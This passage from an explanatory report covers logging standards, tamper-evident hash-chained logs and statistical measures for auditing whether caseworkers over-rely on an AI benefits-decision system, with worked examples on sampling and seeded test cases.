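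In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments. ISO/IEC 24970 still appears to be a final draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the German edition as a project based on that draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a European catalogue of standards, also labels ISO/IEC 24970 a final draft.

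The European draft is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the European standards bodies, gives 28 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry and 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. It warns readers not to refer to it as a European Standard. Comments from an enquiry can change the substance of a draft, while committees normally make only editorial changes to a final draft, so an office designing its log now can rely more on ISO/IEC 24970.

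### What ISO/IEC 24970 covers

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) contains the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 sent out for comment in November 2025, and the committee may have changed details since. It describes a log as a series of entries, each of which can include a time, a source (such as a software component or a user), an event type code, the data itself and the event's severity. For the refused claim, the office would have separate entries for the recommendation, the caseworker's decision and the appeal. The draft requires connections between entries to be traceable when this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

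The draft's sample event codes cover errors, inferences (the model producing an output) and user overrides, but not a user's acceptance of an output. Elsewhere the draft says that a log can include decisions a system makes with human involvement, such as approving a transaction, so acceptances would fit. But in standards, "can" marks a possibility, not a recommendation ("should") or a requirement ("shall"), so that passage would not oblige anyone to log acceptances.

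DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the same draft, lists the events under each of the three kinds of trigger for a log entry:

| Trigger | Events in the draft | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlying inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information | A claim arrives and the system recommends refusal |
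| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift, logging to make model development auditable | Claims from a new kind of gig worker start to arrive |
| Human oversight | No subdivisions; the summary published with the draft mentions manual interventions and audits | A caseworker overrides a refusal |

Human oversight thus has a single clause, while operation has six headings and automated monitoring has five. The rest of the draft has a similar emphasis. It separates the information a log must contain from the information it recommends. VDE's summary merges the two, but most of the items it lists concern failures: error codes and messages, their severity, the operation that failed, any retries and fallbacks, whom the system notified, and how it recovered. These records would help an engineer whose payroll connection had crashed.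 In the leave payment case, however, the software ran as designed and produced a wrong recommendation without crashing, so an investigator would find no error code.

An annex offers an information model, a sample data structure for representing events so that different programs can read them. The annex is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it. The office could use the model for the general layout of its entries and add fields for the initial view, the evidence opened and the reason.

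The draft leaves much of the choice of events to the organisation, but developers must consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant ones to log. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria. If the benefits office's system doesn't log acceptances, an auditor could therefore ask for the documentation justifying the criteria behind that choice. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and logging can slow the system down.

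### What prEN 18229-1 adds

The European draft is mainly for providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service. It requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer, here the benefits office, monitor its operation. Remote biometric identification, such as identifying faces in a crowd, has extra requirements.

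CEN-CENELEC's text describes traceability, in the context of the AI Act's logging article, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction has to be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The system that refused the part-time worker could easily pass that test, because it was the right version and was doing what the office had bought it for. But traceability in this sense doesn't cover whether the caseworker examined the claim.

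The contents list of DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a heading on the individuals involved in review only in the part on biometric identification. For other systems, acceptances and overrides would most likely fall under a section on events that help the deployer monitor operation.

The draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. This definition could be more useful for oversight than was perhaps intended, because it covers a failure to check something. Under it, the office's software could log that a caseworker had closed a claim without opening the payroll record, so an auditor would not have to notice that an entry was absent.

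The draft, prEN 18229-1, takes some of its terms from other standards, including its basic definition of traceability, which comes from EN 18286, on quality management for providers. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reported in July that the British standards body had published EN 18286, so that definition is fairly settled. The draft's note about reconstructing events from logs is new and could still change.

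### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Once the appeal has succeeded, the caseworker or the manager might wish that the caseworker's record for 2 March included a call to the employer. The office can do several things to stop either of them from adding one unnoticed.

Protecting the record can begin with append-only storage, in which the software lets people add entries but not change or delete them. People correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain. This stops ordinary users from altering the record, but it may not stop an administrator who can change the database's settings.

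The office can expose changes by an administrator with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same record always gives the same hash, but adding even a comma changes the hash completely. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.

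The office then links the hashes. For each new record, the software combines the record with the previous hash and calculates a new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it.

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Suppose each record is a number, h(0) is 0, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Someone later changes record 2 from 58 to 59:

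| i | Original record | Original hash | Record after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 58 | 17 | 59 | 18 |
| 3 | 41 | 59 | 41 | 66 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 16 | 74 |

If the culprit changes the record but not the stored hashes, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get 18 where the log has 17. If the culprit also recalculates every hash from record 2 onwards, the log is consistent again, and an auditor can't detect the change from the log alone.

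The office therefore also needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere else, which it could send each night to its external auditor or another agency. If the auditor received 25 and the log now ends in 74, somebody has changed the log. The copy also exposes the deletion of the most recent records, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

The toy formula is too weak for real use, because a culprit who also changed record 4 from 16 to 68 would bring the last hash back to 25. No one knows a practical way to find such a compensating change with SHA-256.

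Even with a strong hash function, this protection has gaps. Between nightly copies, an administrator could alter that day's records and recalculate the chain before anyone outside had seen it. More frequent copies shorten that period. A mismatch also doesn't reveal what the original record contained, so the office still needs backups. If Monday's copy matches and Tuesday's doesn't, the auditor knows to compare Tuesday's records with the backup. The copies won't expose tampering unless someone compares them with the office's chain.

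### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the software puts into it, whether true or false. If the caseworker enters a call to the employer at 10:06 on 2 March that she never made, or a fault makes the software log a warning it never displayed, the chain will preserve the false entry.

A hash chain also doesn't reveal entries that were never written. If the software fails to write a record for one claim, it links the next record to the one before the gap, and every hash is still correct. The ISO/IEC draft describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data is accurate, complete and free from tampering, but a hash chain helps only with tampering.

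The office can check that the log is complete by comparing it with records that the logging software doesn't control. If the model's server produced 1,000 recommendations in March and the office sent out 1,000 decision letters, but the log contains 997 decisions, three are missing. An auditor could check the log's accuracy by comparing a sample of the calls that caseworkers entered with the telephone system's records.

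The office should also know what happens when logging fails. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the documentation should specify this; the draft gives the example of a log that runs out of memory. The benefits office's software could either stop issuing recommendations until the log works again, which would delay payments to people who need them, or carry on without a record. If the office chooses to carry on, it could at least have the software number each recommendation before trying to log it, so that missing entries show up later as gaps in the numbering.

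### Access, retention and personal data

The office can base each person's access on what they use the record for. A caseworker should be able to read and add entries for her own claims. An appeals officer should be able to read the whole record, but only for claims under appeal. The manager should open individual records only when he has a reason. The company that supplied the model needs the inputs, recommendations and overrides to fix the problem with leave payments, but not the names of claimants or caseworkers.

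According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft lets an organisation's own governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The office would be wise to add two rules. The database administrator shouldn't control the outside copy of the hash, because one person could then change both the records and the hash. And the software should log who reads the records, since they contain the earnings and sometimes the illnesses of people the staff may know.

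European data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than their purpose needs, a principle called data minimisation. Detailed decision records are hard to reconcile with this principle. Each one contains data on both the claimant and the caseworker, and the fields that best show whether the caseworker checked the claim also record her working day minute by minute.

The office can store less data without losing much evidence. It can link to the application form and copy only the figures the system used. It can log that she opened a document, and when, without recording her keystrokes. The ISO/IEC draft mentions screenshots as an example of free-form log data, but a screenshot also captures everything else on the screen, so it is better to record a layout number and a few values.

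According to VDE's summary, logs should include user IDs "where privacy permits". If the office left them out, nobody could establish who made a decision or compare one caseworker with another. A code such as R17, with the key stored separately, lets an auditor compare caseworkers without learning who R17 is. The code doesn't make the caseworker anonymous, because in a team of five a colleague could probably identify her from her shifts.

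The law sets minimum retention periods for some logs, and beyond those the office has to judge how long a record remains useful. Under the European draft, if harm would be irreversible, the provider has to ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For an ordinary refusal, the office could keep the decision, the inputs and the reason at least until the deadline for appeals has passed and any appeal is over. It could delete the detailed timings sooner, once the auditors have finished with them.

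Deletion causes a technical problem, because nobody can recalculate h(i) without record i. The office can solve it by hashing each record separately, as d(i) = H(record i), and building the chain from those hashes:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), d(i))

When the retention period ends, the office deletes the record but keeps d(i), so an auditor can still verify the whole chain. The software should log the deletion and the rule that allowed it, so that nobody can pass off the removal of an awkward record as routine. If a record holds little more than a case number and the word "grant" or "refuse", someone could work out the decision by hashing both versions and checking which one matches d(i). To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the record.

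## Can a log show that reviewers rely too much on the AI?

A log can show that reviewers seldom disagree with an AI system, but not, by itself, that they should disagree more. That depends on how often the system is wrong and whether the reviewers could have known. Several signs in a log are still worth watching, and some become much more informative when the office adds information the log doesn't usually include, such as the system's error rate or what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation.

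### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two caseworkers each review the same 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a claim. The system is wrong on 100 of them, and each caseworker overrides 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 45 | 5 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Error-catch rate | 45% | 5% |
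| Right final decisions | 940 (94%) | 860 (86%) |

A and B have the same override rate, so a dashboard showing only that rate would not distinguish them. The system alone would have been right 90% of the time. A's accuracy is four percentage points higher than that, and B's is four points lower. B overrides 5% of the right recommendations and 5% of the wrong ones, which is what the office could expect if she chose 50 recommendations at random.

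*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely final accuracy can vary at a given override rate. When the system is right 90% of the time and reviewers override 5% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 85%, if every override is a mistake, to 95%, if every override is a correction. The paper's measure of the quality of reliance, Q, gives a reviewer's position in that range. A scores (94 − 85) / (95 − 85) = 0.9, and B scores 0.1. In this example, Q equals the share of overrides that were right.

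If the office knows its system's error rate, it can draw some firm conclusions from the override rate. Suppose the system made 100 errors. If reviewers overrode it only 50 times, they caught at most half of the errors. If they overrode it more than 200 times, they must have done worse than the system alone, because at most 100 of those overrides fixed an error and the rest, more than 100, introduced new ones.

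*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, also recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. It adds that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors "is not reviewing". That claim is too strong for a short period. If a system errs in 1% of cases, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A reviewer can also check carefully and still miss errors. But having no overrides in several thousand cases would be a good reason to investigate.

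Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from her willingness to override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for people checking AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

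Here H is the reviewer's error-catch rate, F is the share of right recommendations she overrides, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means she is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. A higher c means she is more reluctant to override. For reviewer A, H is 0.45 and F is 5/900, which gives a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of about 1.3. For reviewer B, H and F are both 0.05, so d′ is zero.

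These formulas work only if the right answers are known and the reviewer has seen enough errors. A reviewer who has seen four errors and caught none has an H of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, which gives her an H of 10% and makes the calculation possible. But four errors are still very little evidence about a reviewer.

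### When the override rate changes, or doesn't

The log can show the same drop in overrides whether or not caseworkers are catching a smaller share of the system's errors. Suppose the office's overrides drop from 50 a month to 20, and 12 of the 20 are right. If the developers have meanwhile cut the system's errors from 100 a month to 40, the caseworkers are still catching 30% of them. If the system still makes 100 errors a month, they are catching 12%.

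A drop on the day a new model version went live suggests that the new version caused it, while a slow decline under one version suggests that the caseworkers or the claims changed. The office should also check what its managers were doing at the time, because Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

A steady override rate can be more worrying than a falling one. If the system gets worse, as the heart-sound system did, attentive reviewers should override it more often. If errors rise from 100 to 200 a month while overrides stay at 50, reviewers are catching at most 25% of the errors.

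Decisions can also improve as overrides fall, even if reviewers get no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment where adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people more inclined to follow the advice, and the researchers found no evidence that this effect differed between right and wrong advice. They caution against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. An office that saw fewer overrides and higher accuracy could easily draw that conclusion.

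### Time, documents and edits

Review time is good evidence only when it is too short for the caseworker to have read the file. If the application takes at least a minute to read and a caseworker decides four seconds after opening the file, she didn't read it. A quick decision isn't always careless, though, because an experienced caseworker can recognise a duplicate claim in seconds. A long review time proves little, since a file can stay open while nobody reads it.

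Review times are more useful for judging the workload. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that reviewers have more time than a competent person needs to make the decision. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, a caseworker can do 35 in a seven-hour day. If her office gives her 60 cases a day, it can tell without examining individual records that she can't review them all properly.

The list of documents she opened is more useful to an auditor, but how useful depends on which documents they were. The payroll summary that the caseworker opened before refusing the part-time worker's claim could only confirm the system's mistake, while the payslip would have exposed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding from software development, where 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks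 instead of producing evidence they could have used to diagnose them.

The log should also record use of the evidence separately from use of the AI's explanation. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while people who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. The relationships were weak, and the study doesn't establish which came first. People who already doubt a system may be more likely to look at the evidence. Still, an office that counted a click on "Why this recommendation?" as a check on the AI would be counting behavior associated with greater reported reliance on it.

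*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking how often people click through to sources. It argues that heavy use of a system with little verification of its output may be a sign of over-reliance, even when the conventional measures look fine. This is probably the best use of document logs, since an office can act on the pattern before a bad decision comes to light.

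When the AI drafts text, reviewers can accept part of it, so the override rate is no longer a suitable measure. Ibrahim and colleagues propose edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. Suppose the benefits system drafts a letter with the sentence "The claimant is entitled to support", and the caseworker inserts "not". This reverses the decision, but it adds only four characters, counting the space, to make a sentence of 39, so the distance is about 10%. Rewriting the greeting and the closing paragraph instead would produce a much larger distance without changing the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing the meaning of the two versions by sentence and paragraph. That would help, but the software would have to give enough weight to a word like "not".

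### Comparing one reviewer with another

Comparing caseworkers' override rates can show patterns that the office-wide rate doesn't, such as one person who accepts every recommendation. The comparison is fair only if they get similar claims. Someone who handles self-employed applicants may override more often because the system is worse at irregular earnings. Assigning claims at random would solve this problem, but it would give hard claims to people who don't specialise in them.

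Chance also produces large differences between reviewers. Suppose ten caseworkers each review 100 recommendations a month, and each has a 5% chance of overriding any given one. Typically, one might override two in a month and another nine, and a manager who spoke to the first about complacency would be reacting to chance. Several months of data would make the comparison more reliable if the model and the mix of claims stayed the same.

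Even a real difference in override rates doesn't show which reviewer is doing better. Reviewer B could make the decisions worse by doubling her override rate if she still chose which cases to override at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates, reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend. It warns, however, that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good oversight and that someone also has to read individual cases.

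### How often should a reviewer disagree?

An override rate of 5% sounds low, but low compared with what? One baseline is how often the reviewer would disagree with the system if she decided every claim on her own. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, she is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong on a claim the system gets wrong than on any other. For 1,000 claims this gives:

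| | Her own view is right | Her own view is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each claim has only two possible answers, so she and the system disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The rate of disagreement is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, or 260 claims. If she overrides 50, the recommendation seems to have changed her decision on at least 210 claims.

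In practice, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A confusing payroll record can mislead both the system and the caseworker, which makes them disagree less often. But even if she were wrong on every claim the system got wrong, they would still disagree on 100 claims, because she makes 100 more errors than it does. An override rate of 5% is below that minimum too, so it is still evidence of deference, as long as the 80% figure is accurate. The office would have to estimate that figure from views caseworkers recorded before seeing the recommendation, or from claims they decided without the AI.

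It doesn't follow that she defers too much. The system is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. If she can't tell which disagreements the system is right about, she should defer in all of them and be right on 90% of claims instead of 80%. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point. When people can't detect a pattern in a system's errors, they will be most accurate if they follow whichever party is right more often. If she could always tell who was right, she would override exactly 80 recommendations and be right on 98% of claims. Her override rate would still be only 8%, far below 26%.

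Most reviewers are between those two cases. They have some evidence about a claim, but it is sometimes misleading. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy for them is to require less evidence to refuse a claim when the system recommends refusal than when it recommends a grant. A caseworker who follows this strategy will disagree with the system less often than one who ignores the system's recommendations.

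*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strong a reviewer's contrary evidence should be before she overrides a recommendation. In the benefits office, the recommendation is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should override only when her evidence is at least nine times as likely to turn up with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If the benefit of overriding a wrong recommendation is three times that of leaving a right one alone, the threshold falls to three. How much she should defer therefore depends partly on the stakes, and the risk of a wrong refusal that leaves a family unable to pay its rent may justify many more overrides than a log's accuracy figures would suggest.

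*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates losses from relying on the AI too much or too little from losses due to failing to distinguish between cases. This distinction matters for Reviewer B, whose override rate and error-catch rate are both 5%. She appears to trust the system too much, but if she can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, she would do better to trust it more. Pressing her to override more often would do harm unless she got better evidence or training.

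### Measures that need a first judgement

An office that records what reviewers think before they see the recommendation can observe deference directly. The simplest measure is the switch fraction, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula:

Switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the AI / decisions with initial disagreement

Schemmer and colleagues divide those disagreements according to who was right:

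Relative AI reliance = cases where the reviewer switched to the AI's right answer / cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her right answer / cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong

Take the benefits office's original month, in which caseworkers overrode 30 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. Suppose their first views matched the table above, and they never changed a view that the system agreed with:

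| Initial disagreement | Claims | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, caseworker wrong | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| AI wrong, caseworker right | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 260 | 210 | 50 |

The switch fraction is 210/260, or 81%. Relative AI reliance is 160/180, or 89%, and relative self-reliance is 30/80, or 38%. If the caseworkers had switched at random 81% of the time, relative AI reliance would have been 81% and relative self-reliance 19%. Both actual figures are higher, so the caseworkers have some ability to tell good advice from bad, even though they gave up a right answer 50 times. The office can calculate the switch fraction from its log alone, but it needs the right answers to calculate the other two.

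The two relative measures have to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI, using reviews chosen so that the advice was right half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%, which means that participants switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. The researchers took the self-reliance figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but because the two switching rates are so close, participants seem to have been stubborn more than discerning. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, they switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which is better but still modest evidence of discernment.

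Agreement with an AI is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because people often reach the same answer on their own. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AIs. On one task where the AIs all agreed, participants' final answers matched the advice 91% of the time, but those who had first disagreed switched only 56% of the time.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

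Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a caseworker first puts a claimant's regular earnings at €900, the system estimates €1,400 and she settles on €1,200, the weight is 300/500, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, and it doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. For the part-time worker, €900 was correct, so any change was a mistake.

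If a log doesn't record what caseworkers decided before they saw the AI's recommendation, an office can estimate how often they switch to it by comparing caseworkers who see it with caseworkers who don't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this with data from experiments in which some people decided without AI. If 26% of decisions differ from the recommendation when caseworkers can't see it, and 5% differ when they can, showing it removes (26 − 5)/26, or 81%, of the disagreement. This method works only if the two groups handle similar claims, and it gives a group average, not a figure for each person.

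Asking for a first judgement may also change the second. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can become anchored to their initial answer. If the benefits office asks for first views on a tenth of its claims, its caseworkers may defer less to the AI on those claims than on the rest.

### How well have researchers tested these measures?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no consensus on how to measure it. Ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance and 13 used some measure of over-reliance. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, but neither measure shows whether people were right to rely on the AI. There is still little research on whether the measures are valid across different kinds of work.

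The choice of definition can change the result. On the 20 claims where the caseworkers and the system were both wrong, the caseworkers accepted a recommendation they already agreed with. The traditional definition counts these claims as over-reliance, which brings the month's total to 70. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because the AI didn't change anyone's mind, which leaves 50. The lower figure is better for judging whether the AI influenced the caseworkers, and the higher one for judging whether review protected claimants.

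There is also little evidence that the measures work outside the laboratory. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, and in seven the AI was simulated. Most studies asked for a judgement before and after the advice, while many workplaces show the recommendation from the start. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes over time, which is what a manager watching a monthly trend most needs to know. These gaps don't make the formulas wrong. But nobody has established what value of relative self-reliance a competent benefits caseworker should reach, so an office has no good basis for setting a pass mark.

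Ibrahim and colleagues point out that measures of agreement and switching assume a single recommendation with a known right answer. In a long exchange with a language model, however, a person may adopt the model's framing of a problem early on and reject its conclusion at the end. The log would then record a rejection, even though the model had shaped the decision.

### When the right answer arrives late or never

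The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The office handling the claims can't measure that effect for most of them, because it never finds out whether the decision was right.

Sometimes the office learns only later that a decision was wrong. The part-time worker's appeal succeeded seven weeks after the refusal, so a report on last month's claims would look almost free of errors. The office should allow the same time for appeals when comparing months, for example by counting those won within three months of each decision, though by then the developers may have replaced the model that made the mistakes.

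More often, the office learns the right answer for only some claims. Suppose that of the 70 wrong recommendations caseworkers accepted in a month, 40 were refusals and 30 were grants. Ten people appeal their refusals and win, and nobody who was wrongly granted money complains. If the office counts each successful appeal as a missed error and each of its 50 overrides as a caught one, it will report that it caught 50 of 60 errors, or 83%. The true rate is 30%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them, so a small number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are good.

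In some cases, no one ever learns which decision was correct. A bank that refuses a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Some benefit claims depend on a judgement, such as whether two people sharing a flat are living as a couple. Experienced officers can disagree about these claims, and no later event will settle them, so the office could at most measure how often its officers agree with one another.

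The reviewer's final decision can't fill the gap. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a recorded human acceptance does not establish that the thing accepted is correct. If the benefits office treated its caseworkers' decisions as the right answers, it would count all 70 accepted errors as correct recommendations and put the system's accuracy at 95% instead of 90%. The system would appear more accurate the more the caseworkers deferred to it. To avoid this, the office has to find some right answers independently, either by placing test cases with known answers among the real ones or by having someone decide a sample of claims again without seeing the recommendation.

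## How can an auditor test whether the oversight works?

An auditor can test human oversight by working out the right decision on some claims and comparing it with what the caseworkers decided. This takes more work than reading the log, so she first checks that the log is complete and that caseworkers follow the office's written procedure.

Auditors distinguish between a control that is documented and one that works. The benefits office may have a policy that a caseworker reviews every recommendation, a training certificate for each caseworker and 1,000 signed-off decisions a month, and still let most wrong recommendations through. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on risks that organisations using AI tend not to measure, calls this "fictional human oversight". It recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection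 to use their own judgement, and whether they could change outcomes.

### Following claims through the office

Suppose the auditor examines the decisions from March. She first compares the log with the model server's count of recommendations and with the number of letters sent. She then picks some letters and looks for the matching log entries, because a sample drawn from the log can't include a claim the log left out. She also traces log entries to the documents and calls they mention.

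She follows each of these claims from application to payment or appeal. She runs the stored inputs through the stored version of the model to see whether it still recommends refusal, reconstructs what the caseworker saw on screen, and confirms that the caseworker had the authority to decide on that date. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, an international standard for banks that use their own models to rate borrowers, already has a similar requirement that rating criteria be written clearly enough for internal auditors to reproduce a rating.

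Twenty traced claims are enough to expose a broken link between two databases, but too few to estimate how often caseworkers miss errors.

Next she checks whether caseworkers follow the office's procedure. Suppose the manual requires them to open the payslip whenever declared and payroll earnings differ by more than €200. The log shows 120 accepted claims with such a gap in March, but caseworkers opened the payslip in only 36. The log doesn't record why, so she sits with the caseworkers and learns that payslips load slowly and that the office ranks staff by claims closed per day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes it a condition of real oversight that overriding does not harm the reviewer's career under such a target. Reminding staff of the manual would probably achieve little here.

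### Deciding accepted claims a second time

In a blind re-review, a second officer decides a claim without seeing the system's recommendation or the first decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases where caseworkers agreed with the system for rubber-stamping. These are the right cases to check because they include every system error the caseworkers missed.

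The auditor has to decide how many to sample. If 2% of acceptances are wrong, a randomly chosen one has a 98% chance of being right, and the chance that all n claims in a sample are right is 0.98ⁿ. She wants that chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

So 149 random claims give her a 95% chance of including at least one wrong acceptance. The number rises quickly as errors get rarer:

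| Share of acceptances that are wrong | Claims needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The formula assumes a large pool of claims. With only 950 acceptances in the month, about 140 would be enough.

The precision of an estimated error rate depends much more on the number of decisions sampled than on the percentage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece, describes an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 recommendations a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. If the team still checks 100 a week, its coverage drops from 10% to 2%. The article is right that far more errors will get through unchecked, but a random sample of 100 measures the error rate of 5,000 recommendations almost as precisely as that of 1,000.

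The second officer may miss a wrong acceptance even when the sample includes one. If she recognises 80% of errors, the auditor needs a sample of 186 claims, rather than 149, for a 95% chance of finding one. She will also raise false alarms. In the month's original figures, 70 of the 950 acceptances were wrong, so a sample of 149 would contain about 11 wrong acceptances and 138 correct ones. An officer who is right 80% of the time on her own would disagree with about nine of the 11 and about 28 of the 138, so only about a quarter of the decisions she disagreed with would be wrong.

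The auditor therefore needs a third person to settle the disagreements, with more time and without knowing who gave which answer. This person should also decide some of the claims on which the first two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

Suppose they settle all 149 claims correctly and find 11 errors. That is 7.4% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 13%. For the whole month, this implies about 70 wrong acceptances, with a range of about 40 to 120. If they also re-review all 50 overrides and find that 30 were right, the auditor can estimate the error-catch rate as 30 / (30 + 70) = 30%, with a plausible range of 20% to 43%.

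To blind the second officer, the office has to remove the recommendation, the first caseworker's notes and the letter to the claimant from the file. It should also mix overrides with acceptances, so that she can't infer the first decision from a claim being in her pile.

The second caseworker should be free to telephone the employer, because the payroll figure that misled the first caseworker may otherwise mislead her too. But if the employer has corrected its records since the first decision in March, she may reach the right answer using information that nobody had then. In that case, the auditor has to record separately that the decision was wrong and whether the first caseworker could have known.

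### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Blind re-review tests caseworkers only on errors the system happened to make that month. An auditor can choose the errors by using seeded cases, which have known right answers and which reviewers can't distinguish from ordinary work. The best evidence on seeded cases comes from airport screeners, who examine X-ray images all day and rarely see a bomb.

Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software inserted the item. The software records a hit or a miss. After a hit, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image, since the passenger could also be carrying a real weapon.

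Some systems instead show a stored image of an entire bag. An airport can check these images for realism beforehand. It can also include images of harmless bags, so that it can measure false alarms as well as hits.

The UK's version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2023, forbids any sign that an image is fictional until the result message appears. Screeners must log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. Only authorised people may manage the system, and the authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

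In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software inserted a fictional item into 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many tests an airport needs before a screener's hit rate is reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance.

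| Reliability | Tests per screener, first half-year | Tests per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

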